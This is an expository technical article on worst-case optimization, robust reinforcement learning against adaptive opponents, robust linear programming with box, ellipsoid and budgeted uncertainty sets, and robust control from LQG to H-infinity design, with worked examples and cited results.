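# Worst-case optimization and robust reinforcement learning against adaptive opponents

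## Average-case and worst-case objectives

Worst-case optimization chooses the decision that gives the best result under the least favourable conditions the designer allows for. The usual alternative, expected-value optimization, assumes a model of the world and chooses the decision that does best on average in that model. Operations researchers practise worst-case optimization as robust optimization, and engineers practise it as robust control. Robust reinforcement learning applies the same idea to programs that learn how to act by trial and error. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace its methods to both older fields.

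The choice between average-case and worst-case objectives matters most when there is an opponent. A policy tuned for average performance can do badly in rare situations, and an opponent who studies the policy can bring those situations about. Advocates of worst-case design therefore claim that it outperforms expected-value tuning once opponents adapt. Whether it does depends on what the opponent knows, when the opponent learns it, and how much performance the worst-case policy gives up under ordinary conditions.

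### Two ways to score a policy

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. It may name a single action or give each available action a probability. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects in one run, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected-value objective is the average return over the runs the policy could produce. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, give the standard definition, which written out term by term is

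$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where π is the policy, $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs under π. The average presupposes a single model of how the world responds to each action. The worst-case objective replaces that model with a list of cases, the uncertainty set. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set and $J(\pi, P)$ for the average return of π when the world behaves as case P. The robust objective, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, and the policy that maximizes it are then

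$$W(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} W(\pi)$$

A worst-case objective scores each policy by its expected return against the member of a set that harms it most, and selects the policy with the highest score. The members can be physical disturbances, faulty parameters or moves by an opponent. When they are probability distributions, the set is called an ambiguity set. The formula still averages over chance events, but the designer no longer assumes that a single known distribution governs them.

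Average-case and worst-case objectives can favor different policies. For example, policy A receives a reward of 10 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right, while policy B receives 4 and 5. The ordinary opponent goes left 90% of the time, so A averages 9.0 and B averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. Expected-value optimization picks A, but worst-case optimization picks B, because B's lowest reward is 4 and A's is 0.

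That ranking is the maximin rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it in papers of 1939 and 1945 and in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald treated a decision under uncertainty as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an imaginary second player, who has seen the decision, picks the least favourable state of the world. The rule needs no probabilities for those states. Moos and colleagues see this as its main weakness too, because the designer ignores whatever is known about which cases are likely, and the solution is too conservative.

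The designer can guarantee a higher average payoff by randomizing than by always playing B. Suppose the designer plays A with probability p and B otherwise. The average payoff is 4 + 6p if the opponent goes left and 5 − 5p if the opponent goes right. The two are equal at p = 1/11, where both are 50/11, or about 4.55. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent who goes left with probability 5/11 holds both A and B to an average of 50/11. This is the value of the game, which is both the highest average payoff the designer can guarantee and the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can hold the designer. The policy with p = 1/11 is called the guarded mixture below.

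| Policy | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right | Ordinary opponent (90% left) | Opponent knows the policy | Opponent also sees the realized choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| A with probability 1/11, otherwise B | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 3.64 |

Nominal conditions are the ordinary ones the model assumes, here an opponent who goes left 90% of the time. The price of robustness is the nominal performance the designer gives up for a better worst case. Moving from A to the guarded mixture lowers the nominal payoff by 9 − 50/11 = 49/11, or about 4.45, which is nearly half of A's nominal payoff, and raises the worst-case payoff from 0 to about 4.55.

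### Four kinds of adversary

"Adversary" covers opponents with very different powers, and a policy that is safe against one may be helpless against another.

The weakest opponent is fixed in advance and behaves the same way whatever policy it meets. The ordinary opponent in the example is of this kind, as is a replayed recording of an old attack. Expected-value tuning is the right approach against such an opponent, and it can tolerate a poor estimate of the opponent's behavior. A beats B as long as the opponent goes left more than 5/11 of the time, so a designer who estimated 90% when the true figure was 50% would still have correctly chosen A.

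A stronger adversary knows the policy, including its probabilities, and picks the behaviour that does most damage to it. Game theorists call that behaviour the best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as the opponent policy that minimizes the value of the policy it faces. A policy's exploitability is then the gap between the value of the game and what the policy earns against its best response: 4.55 for A, 0.55 for B, zero for the guarded mixture. (Measuring it in real games such as poker takes far more work.)

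Against this adversary A earns nothing, since the best response is always to go right. The designer rarely knows which opponent will turn up, so let q be the chance of meeting one that adapts in this way, with the ordinary opponent otherwise. A then averages 9(1 − q). The guarded mixture averages 50/11 in either case. The mixture wins when

$$9(1-q) < \frac{50}{11}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{49}{99} \approx 0.49$$

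The payoff changes linearly as the designer moves probability from the mixture toward A, with a slope of 4.9 − 9.9q, so no compromise between the two does better than both at any q. A is the best policy when q is below 49/99, and the more careful mixture is best when q is above it.

Some adversaries also react during play. In the example, such an opponent sees whether the draw came out A or B before moving. It goes right against A and left against B, so a policy that plays A with probability p earns 4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. The guarded mixture's guarantee drops to 3.64, so randomizing is now worse than always playing B, which guarantees 4. The chance of facing such an opponent must also be higher for B to outperform A, above 49/89, or about 0.55.

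*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) studies algorithms that must answer each request before they see the next. It separates an "oblivious" adversary, which knows the algorithm but must fix all its requests in advance, from adaptive adversaries, which choose each request after seeing the earlier answers. The oblivious adversary can play a best response to a known policy, but it cannot see the algorithm's random choices. The paper measures performance by the competitive ratio, roughly the algorithm's cost divided by the optimal cost of serving the same requests. For a memory cache that holds $K$ pages, no deterministic algorithm can achieve a ratio below $K$, while a randomized one achieves $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ against the oblivious adversary. With 100 pages, that is about 5.2 instead of 100. The strongest adaptive adversary may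 serve its own requests optimally after the fact, and the paper proves that any ratio a randomized algorithm can guarantee against it can also be guaranteed by some deterministic algorithm.

The benefit of randomizing therefore depends heavily on whether the opponent sees the result of the coin flip, which Albers, in *Online algorithms*, calls the crucial question. The same condition appears in work on decisions under uncertain probabilities. *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) shows that for any attitude to risk that is averse to ambiguity, there is some problem in which a randomized decision strictly beats every deterministic one. The paper assumes that the randomizing device is independent of all the uncertain factors in the problem, and an opponent who reacts to the draw breaks that assumption. When play is repeated, a designer who makes one draw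 and keeps it reveals it in the first round, and the opponent can exploit it from then on. Making a fresh draw each round and hiding it until the opponent has moved preserves the 4.55.

The last kind of adversary retrains between games, after each new defence, and the designer then defends again. Suppose the designer answers each attack with whichever of A and B does best against it. The opponent responds to A by going right, so the designer switches to B. The opponent then goes left, and the designer returns to A. Each defence works against the attack that prompted it, but the cycle never ends. Something similar happened to the Go program KataGo, whose developer added positions from a known attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the defended program never lost to the original attacker. They then retrained that attacker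 against it, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker won 92% of games.

### The fresh-adversary test

That experiment follows a general procedure. The tester freezes the finished policy, trains a new adversary against it alone, and records the policy's return against that adversary. As Timbers and colleagues explain, once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent environment whose optimal policy is the best response. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore search for that response.

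The search may fall short, and the error runs in one direction. Write $J(\pi, \nu)$ for the return of policy π against adversary ν, and $\hat{\nu}$ for the adversary that the training produced. Then

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu) \le J(\pi, \hat{\nu})$$

because $\hat{\nu}$ is only one of the adversaries over which the minimum runs. The test gives an upper bound on the true worst case. Say a sluggish adversary trained against A learns to go right only 60% of the time. The tester would record a worst case of 4 for A, the same as for B, when the truth is 0. A bad result therefore proves that a policy is weak, while a good one may mean only that the attacker was. (Sampling error adds some blur, since each return is itself an average over a limited number of runs.)

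Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same point for image classifiers in terms of losses, where any particular attack gives a lower bound on the true risk. One defence had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but 0% under their stronger attack. Learned opponents in games can also underestimate the worst case. Timbers and colleagues' method recovered only 69% of the known exploitability of a poker player that always calls. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence on Go programs, and in three of them the defended program seemed unusually hard to beat. They attribute this to attackers that got stuck during training, since the final attacker beat those programs too.

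A tester can tighten the bound by training more adversaries and more varied ones. Andam and colleagues trained six defended controllers for simulated robots and attacked each with 432 configurations of one learned attack, which distorts the controller's sensor readings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with those that worked best against another. Attack settings tuned on one system and reused on another will therefore make the second look more robust than it is. They then used 2,328 attackers per controller, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200.

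Averaging over attackers can hide failures, because a policy with a good mean can still collapse against a few of them. A fairer report gives both the score without any attack and the lowest score across all attacks tested, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) does. The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Andam and colleagues compared six methods on a simulated running robot, and WocaR-RL had both the highest score without an attack, 5,666, and the lowest worst score, −89. Their own method scored 4,781 and 4,111. They reported those figures on their own method, and its worst score is only an upper bound on its worst-case performance, since an untested attack could lower it. Still, the large pool of attackers makes the result harder to dismiss than most.

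### The claim as four premises

The claim that worst-case policies beat expected-value policies against adapting opponents rests on four premises. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. The opponent will find and use a weakness. The weather does not study a bridge before it blows, and many human opponents are too busy or too poorly informed to work out a best response. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) contains the standard objection, that worst-case analysis is overly pessimistic because it assumes an environment hostile to the agent. In the example the premise has a number: the chance of an adapting opponent must exceed 49/99.

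2. The uncertainty set contains what the opponent will do. Suppose the designer assumes that any opponent goes left at least 60% of the time. Under that set A is itself the worst-case optimum, with a guarantee of 6 and no price to pay, and the guarantee is worthless against an opponent who always goes right. A set that is too large fails in the other direction and buys protection against things that never happen. Designers can trim it, for instance with a budget on how much may go wrong at once.

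3. Training comes close to the worst-case optimum. With two policies and two moves anyone can solve for p by hand. Larger problems need a learner, and a typical recipe alternates between training the adversary with the policy frozen and training the policy with the adversary frozen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, describe the trouble with this: each side keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve, so training becomes unstable and may never converge. Nor does the procedure come with any formal certificate of robustness, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. Near misses can be expensive. A learner that settles on playing A 30% of the time instead of 9% guarantees only 3.5, which is less than B guarantees with no randomizing at all.

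4. The loss avoided exceeds the price paid, once each is weighted by how often it arises. If the price of robustness is C and the worst case improves by L, caution pays when the chance of an adapting opponent is above C / (C + L). Here C is 49/11 and L is 50/11, which gives 49/99 again. The threshold moves a good deal with the nominal conditions. If the ordinary opponent went left only 60% of the time, A would average 6, the price of the guarded mixture would fall to about 1.45, and a 24% chance of meeting an adapting opponent would be enough to justify it.

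## Robust optimization and the price of robustness

Robust optimization computes exact worst-case optima for problems with thousands of variables, without training an opponent. It grew out of a practical fault in linear programming. A linear program chooses quantities x that minimize a cost while keeping several weighted sums of those quantities within limits. The solver treats every cost, weight and limit as exact, although most are measurements or forecasts.

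### The robust counterpart

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, replace the single program with a family of programs, one for each combination of costs c, weights A and limits b in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. The robust counterpart of the family is

$$\min_{x,\,t} \; t \quad \text{such that} \quad c^{T}x \le t, \;\; Ax \le b \quad \text{for all } (c, A, b) \in \mathcal{U}$$

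A plan that satisfies these conditions meets every constraint whichever member of $\mathcal{U}$ turns out to be the true data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) called such a plan robust feasible, and the one with the lowest guaranteed cost $t$ robust optimal. The definition assumes that the planner must fix $x$ before the true data are known. It allows no constraint violation while the data lie in $\mathcal{U}$ and provides no guarantee when they fall outside it.

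The words "for all" stand for infinitely many constraints. To reduce them to a few, the planner asks which coefficients strain each constraint most. Take a single constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, where each coefficient $a_j$ has a nominal value $\bar a_j$ and may differ from it by up to $d_j$. A. L. Soyster studied this case in 1973 and let every coefficient vary independently over its whole interval, which makes the uncertainty set a box. The worst case then puts every coefficient at whichever end of its interval raises the sum, and the robust constraint is

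$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \sum_j d_j |x_j| \le b$$

To keep the problem linear, the planner replaces each $|x_j|$ with a new variable $y_j$ and adds the constraints $-y_j \le x_j \le y_j$, so an ordinary solver can handle it.

In a packing problem with a capacity of 100, each item weighs 10, give or take 2. The nominal plan packs ten items. The box counterpart uses the maximum weight of 12 for every item and packs eight, because eight weigh at most 96 and nine could weigh 108. The price of robustness is two items out of ten, or 20%.

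### Small errors in the Netlib problems

In real problems, protection can worsen the objective much less, and solutions without it can be much more fragile. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programs from Netlib, a public library of test problems. They treated coefficients as exact if they were simple fractions or appeared in equality constraints, and randomly perturbed the rest by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those, and reached 210,000% in one problem, PILOT4.

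One constraint of PILOT4, which Ben-Tal and colleagues print in full, shows how errors this small can do so much harm. It requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. At the solver's optimum, one positive term of about 104,958 and negative terms totaling about 104,935 leave exactly that amount. The negative terms have coefficients such as 8.598819, which nobody is likely to know to seven digits. An error of 0.1% in those coefficients can change the sum by about 105, four and a half times the requirement. When the errors were drawn at random within the same 0.1%, the constraint failed in half of 1,000 draws, and the shortfall averaged 125% of the requirement.

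Protection against errors of 0.1% raised the objective by less than 1% in each of the Netlib problems. A likely reason is that a linear program often has many solutions almost as good as the optimum, and some of these leave a margin in constraints that the optimum meets exactly. But the result covers only errors of 0.1%, and the study exempted equality constraints. An opponent who can change coefficients by 20%, as in the packing problem, may worsen the planner's objective far more.

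### Ellipsoids

A box allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once. If the errors are random and independent, that almost never happens, because some items come out heavy and others light. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, therefore require

$$\text{mean of } \textstyle\sum_j a_j x_j \; + \; \Omega \times \text{its standard deviation} \; \le \; b$$

where the planner chooses the safety parameter Ω. This is exactly the robust counterpart for an uncertainty set shaped like an ellipsoid around the average coefficients. The margin is smaller than the box's because the standard deviation of a sum of n similar independent errors grows with √n, while the box's allowance grows with n. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a violation is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$, and Ω = 5.24 brings it down to about one in a million. The standard deviation involves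 a square root, so the problem is no longer linear. It becomes a conic quadratic program, which is harder to solve but still tractable.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared the two sets by designing a 40-ring antenna. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the antenna responds almost evenly to signals from the wanted directions and as little as possible to those from elsewhere. The table gives the unwanted response, where lower is better. Both robust designs allowed for errors of 0.1% in the weights, and each range comes from 100 random draws of the errors.

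| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The ellipsoidal design's computed performance is 3.6 times worse than the nominal design's, and the box design's is 6 times worse, but no real antenna could reach the nominal figure. Both robust designs also held up against errors 20 times larger than they allowed for, although at 2% error the ellipsoidal design slightly violated its limits on the wanted signal and the box design did not. The test used random errors, the case in which an ellipsoid does best.

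Sometimes protection barely worsens performance under the expected conditions. In another of their examples, a framework of bars had to be as rigid as possible under one given load. The nominal design gave way 17 times as much under a stray load 1% as large as it did under the main load. A robust design withstood stray loads of up to 10%, and under the main load it gave way 0.24% more than the nominal one.

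Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that ellipsoids are suitable only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare. Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that this holds for a problem like PILOT4, whose true coefficients are fixed but unknown to the planner. They also question what a probability guarantee means to someone who takes a gamble only once, such as a person who depends on a single pension fund.

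### A budget of deviations

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced an uncertainty set in 2003 and 2004 that limits the total deviation and keeps the problem linear. Each coefficient can still move by up to $d_j$, but the moves, as fractions of $d_j$, can add up to no more than a budget Γ. A budget of 0 gives the nominal problem, and a budget equal to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the box. In between, Γ is roughly the number of coefficients that can take their worst-case values at once.

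Write $e_j = d_j |x_j|$ for the exposure of coefficient j, the most that an error in it can add to the sum. The margin that the plan needs is the answer to a small maximization problem, in which an opponent spreads the budget over the exposures:

$$\max_{z} \; \sum_j e_j z_j \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma, \;\; 0 \le z_j \le 1$$

For a whole-number Γ the answer is the sum of the Γ largest exposures. A maximum inside a constraint is awkward for a solver, and linear programming duality removes it. Every linear maximization problem has a partner, its dual, which is a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

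$$\min_{\lambda,\,\mu} \; \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j \mu_j \quad \text{such that} \quad \lambda + \mu_j \ge e_j, \;\; \lambda, \mu_j \ge 0$$

Any λ and μ that satisfy these conditions give an upper bound on the damage, and the best choice gives the damage exactly. Suppose the exposures are 5, 3 and 1 and Γ is 2. The opponent takes the two largest and does damage of 8. The dual solution λ = 3 and μ = (2, 0, 0) also gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

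The planner can now write the robust constraint as

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j \mu_j \le b, \qquad \lambda + \mu_j \ge d_j y_j, \qquad -y_j \le x_j \le y_j, \qquad \lambda, \mu_j \ge 0$$

and let the solver choose λ and μ along with x. The minimization sign can go because one pair (λ, μ) that fits under the limit is enough to prove that the worst case fits too. Everything left is linear, and the problem gains only one λ for each constraint and one μ for each uncertain coefficient.

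The structure of a budgeted set also helps with yes-or-no decisions, such as which roads to include in a route. When the planner protects against uncertain costs using a list of recorded scenarios, even simple problems become NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) explain in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that with a budgeted set, the robust problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the nominal one can.

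### Random errors and a deliberate opponent

With a budget of three deviations, the packing plan holds nine items. They weigh at most 90 + 3 × 2 = 96, while ten could weigh 106. The overflow column below assumes that the weights are independent and uniformly distributed between 8 and 12.

| Items packed | All weigh 10 | Three weigh 12 | All weigh 12 | Chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 106 | 120 | 50% |
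| 9 | 90 | 96 | 108 | 0.14% |
| 8 | 80 | 86 | 96 | 0% |

A normal approximation puts the overflow chance for nine items at 0.2%, slightly above the exact 0.14%. If the weights were more spread out, with each item equally likely to weigh 8 or 12, nine items would overflow about 2% of the time.

Nine items fit for any budget up to five, so the number of items does not change smoothly with the budget. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, found a related effect in power grids that must absorb an uncertain amount of wind power. Beyond some point the grid cannot use any more wind power, so a larger budget raises the predicted worst-case cost without changing the plan.

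A budget also carries a probability guarantee for any mix of exposures. Suppose n errors are independent and average zero, and write $\xi_j$ for each one as a fraction of its maximum, so that it lies between −1 and 1. The plan leaves room for the Γ largest exposures. Call that group S and let r be the smallest exposure in it. An overflow requires

$$\sum_{j \notin S} e_j \xi_j > \sum_{j \in S} e_j (1 - \xi_j) \ge r \sum_{j \in S} (1 - \xi_j)$$

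Dividing by r and rearranging gives $\sum_j w_j \xi_j > \Gamma$, where each weight $w_j$ is 1 inside S and at most 1 outside it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent errors, shows that the chance of an overflow is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$.

The bound is weak for nine items but becomes useful for larger problems. With a capacity of 10,000, the nominal plan packs 1,000 items and full protection packs 833. A budget of 100 deviations allows 980 items, and by the bound, the chance of an overflow is below 0.7%. The price of robustness falls from about 17% under full protection to 2% with this budget, because independent errors largely cancel in a big load.

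An opponent can coordinate the errors. If they set all nine items to 12, the items weigh 108 and the 0.14% no longer applies, because Hoeffding's inequality, the only step of the derivation that needs independence, fails. A scale that reads low could cause the same errors by accident. The budget guarantee still holds against anyone who changes up to Γ items, even if they read the plan first and pick the most damaging ones, because the maximization over z already allows for that choice.

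Large loads therefore look safer than they are. An opponent has to make six of the nine items heavy to overflow the small load, but only 101 of the 980 to overflow the large one. The probability formula makes Γ grow with √n, so the share of items an opponent must control shrinks as the problem grows. Against an opponent, it is better to set Γ by counting the items that opponent could affect, for example by bribing suppliers.

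Whether to pack eight or nine items depends on how likely an opponent is. Suppose an overflow loses the whole load. With random weights, eight items deliver 8 on average, nine deliver 8.99 and ten deliver 5, so a planner who maximizes the average and models the errors properly also packs nine. If an opponent who makes every item heavy is present with probability q, nine items deliver 8.99(1 − q) on average, and packing eight becomes better once q passes about 11%. In this example the budgeted plan is the same as the average-case plan, and only full protection holds against an opponent who can change every weight.

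### Budgeted sets from data

In practice a planner often has a record of past costs but no obvious value for Γ or the $d_j$. Fairbrother and colleagues use the recorded cost vectors $\mathcal{U}$ to choose a budgeted set $\mathcal{U}'$ that resembles them, and they measure the resemblance with two factors. The factor α is the smallest number such that every cost vector in $\mathcal{U}'$ is, in every entry, at most α times some weighted average of the recorded vectors. The factor β is defined the same way with $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{U}'$ swapped.

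The product αβ limits how much the planner can lose by using the simpler set. Write $V(x)$ for the worst cost of plan x over the record and $V'(x)$ for its worst cost over the budgeted set. Let x' be the best plan for the budgeted set and x* the best plan for the record. Then

$$V(x') \le \beta V'(x') \le \beta V'(x^*) \le \alpha\beta V(x^*)$$

In the paper's illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the worst recorded cost of the chosen plan is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable. Computing α is NP-hard in general, although β is easy to compute. In the paper's experiments, quick approximate methods found sets with guarantees close to the best possible. The guarantee compares plans only on the recorded costs, so it does not protect against an opponent who responds to the new plan with costs outside the record.

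Dai and Ho (2026), in *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?*, study problems in which a planner makes a decision, observes the outcome and then adjusts the decision. One existing method protects against small disturbances around each data point, and its results approach the true optimum as more data are collected if a technical condition holds. Dai and Ho prove that this condition follows from the method's other, milder assumptions whenever the set of possible outcomes is "simple", meaning that each corner meets exactly as many edges as the set has dimensions.

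If errors can go in only one direction, a budgeted set with a non-integer budget is simple. With a budget of exactly 3, a corner with three errors at their maximum and the others at zero also uses up the budget, so it has one more binding limit than there are dimensions. Changing the budget to 3.01 makes the set simple and secures the guarantee. When errors can go both ways, a small change in the budget does not always help. The convergence result also assumes that past and future cases come from the same distribution. An opponent who changes behaviour after seeing the plan breaks that assumption, however much past data there is.

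## Robust control

Robust optimization fixes a plan's quantities before anyone knows the true data. Feedback control, used in autopilots and thermostats, instead repeatedly measures what has happened and corrects it. The controlled object, called the plant, has a state x, such as an aircraft's pitch angle and rate of rotation. The controller's signal u and a disturbance w, such as a gust, both act on the plant. Feedback can compensate for unforeseen events, but a correction that is too strong or too late can push the plant further off course.

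The standard average-case design is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It assumes that the plant follows known linear equations, that the cost is a sum of squares of the state and the control signal, and that the noise is normally distributed with known strength. The controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a fixed set of gains turns that estimate into a control signal. Under these assumptions, no other controller has a lower average cost.

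By the mid-1970s, LQG control was disappointing engineers who tried it on realistic problems. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recall a classified study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine, which unexpectedly brought the vessel to the surface in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave poor results. Safonov and Fan blame both failures on inadequate attention to stability margins, which measure how wrong the model can be before the controlled system becomes unstable.

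### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether LQG controllers have any margin that holds for every design. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is one small plant with two states:

$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here a prime marks the rate of change, y is the only measurement and v is its noise. The designer believes that the input gain m is exactly 1. The cost is $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$, so q sets how much the designer cares about errors in the state, and σ is the assumed strength of w relative to v. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in its prediction of y, where

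$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

Now let m differ from 1 while the controller stays the same. The polynomial that decides stability has a constant term of 1 + (1 − m)df, and the system is unstable if that term is negative, which happens once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both equal to 1, an input 5.6% stronger or 7.9% weaker than modeled makes the system unstable. With both equal to 100, the upper limit is 0.7%, and larger values make it arbitrarily small. Doyle points out that designers had often raised q and σ as an informal way to make a controller less sensitive to errors.

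The example is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. If the controller can measure both states and needs no filter, the stability polynomial becomes $s^2 + (mf - 2)s + 1$, and the system is stable whenever m is above 2/f. Since f is at least 4, the system stays stable when the input loses up to half its strength or gains any amount. According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that average-optimal controllers with full measurements in general tolerate a 50% reduction or an unlimited increase in every input at once. Safonov and Athans later added a tolerance of 60 degrees in phase, a measure of timing error.

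The fragility comes from the estimator, which predicts the state assuming that m is 1. It also depends on how the designer models the noise. In Doyle's plant, w pushes both states equally. If the designer instead designs the filter for strong noise (σ of a million) that enters only the second state, where the control signal also acts, and keeps q at 1, the controller is stable for m between about 0.52 and 6.05. Doyle suggested adding such fictitious noise as a remedy, though it makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

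The LQG designer averaged over the noise but treated m as known, so the example does not show that averaging is at fault. Because an unstable system has an infinite cost over time, a designer who also averaged over several possible values of m would have rejected any controller that was unstable at one of them.

Few real plants have a sensor for every state, so the guarantees that assume full measurement are of limited use. Doyle concluded in his 1978 paper that designers must check the margins of each design. In *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996), he called the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" and wrote that the guarantees had no practical value.

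### A disturbance that pays for its energy

H∞ control designs for the most harmful disturbance w instead of random noise. It measures the size of a signal by its energy, the integral of its square over time. The vector z contains the quantities to keep small, usually the state and the control signal. The H∞ norm of the controlled system is the square root of the largest possible ratio of the energy of z to the energy of w. Scherer's *Theory of Robust Control* explains that this norm is also the largest amplification at any single frequency. Below, this norm is called the worst-case amplification.

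The designer picks a target γ and looks for a controller that keeps the amplification below it. Scherer shows that this is a game between two players. The controller tries to minimize, and the disturbance to maximize,

$$\int_0^\infty \left( |z|^2 - \gamma^2 |w|^2 \right) dt$$

The disturbance can be any size, but it incurs a penalty of γ² per unit of energy. A low γ makes this penalty small and so describes a stronger opponent.

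The smallest interesting case is a plant with one state, x' = x + u + w, and the cost x² + u². Without control, any error grows exponentially. To solve the game, take a number Y and work out how fast Yx² changes along any path of the system. Completing the squares gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(Yx^2\right) + x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2 = (u + Yx)^2 - \gamma^2 \left(w - \frac{Y}{\gamma^2}x\right)^2 + x^2\left[1 + 2Y - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\right)Y^2\right]$$

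Choose the positive Y that makes the last bracket zero:

$$Y = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 - 1/\gamma^2}}{1 - 1/\gamma^2}$$

Then integrate from a starting state $x_0$ to a distant time when x has died away. The payoff of the game equals $Y x_0^2$, plus the integral of the first square, minus γ² times the integral of the second. The controller minimizes the payoff by setting u = −Yx, which makes the first square zero. The disturbance maximizes it by setting w = Yx/γ². If the system starts at zero, the payoff under this control is at most zero for any disturbance, so the energy of the errors never exceeds γ² times the energy of the disturbance.

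Scherer proves the same result for linear systems of any size and shows that the value is the same whichever player commits first. The controller therefore does no better by randomizing or hiding its gain, unlike the designer in the left-right example. Setting γ to infinity makes the penalty on any disturbance infinite, and the formula then gives the average-optimal gain, 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

With a gain of k, the worst-case amplification is √(1 + k²)/(k − 1), and the cost of bringing x from 1 back to 0 without a disturbance is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)). The second formula also gives the average cost per unit of time under random noise of unit strength, so it measures nominal performance in both cases. The last two columns of the table show the cost starting from x = 1 when an opponent pushes the state away from zero in proportion to the state's size.

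| Design | Gain | Worst-case amplification | Cost with no disturbance | Cost if w = x | Cost if w = 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-optimal | 2.41 | 1.85 | 2.41 | 8.24 | infinite |
| H∞ with γ = 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 2.53 | 4.83 | 54.5 |
| H∞ with γ = 1.2 | 7.01 | 1.18 | 4.17 | 5.00 | 6.25 |

The first step lowers the amplification by 0.30 and raises the nominal cost by less than 5%. The second lowers it by 0.37 and raises the nominal cost by 65%. Per unit of amplification removed, the second step raises the nominal cost about 12 times as much. The first step adds so little because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, the average-optimal gain, while the amplification is already falling steeply there. A gain of 22 would lower the amplification to 1.05, with a nominal cost of about 11.5.

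No controller can achieve a gain below 1. Suppose the system starts at zero and the disturbance is $w = e^{-t}$, which has energy 1/2. For $x$ to stay bounded, the integral of $e^{-t}(u + w)$ must be zero, so the integral of $e^{-t}u$ must be −1/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $u$ must then have energy of at least 1/2, as much as the disturbance has. This holds even for a controller that knows the whole disturbance in advance.

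Of the three gains, 2.41 performs best when the opponent's push is below about 0.18x, 3.10 from there to about 1.05x, and 7.01 beyond that. A little caution therefore helps even against a weak opponent, but a lot of caution helps only against a strong one. The push can also represent a modeling error, since w = ax makes the true system x' = (1 + a)x + u.

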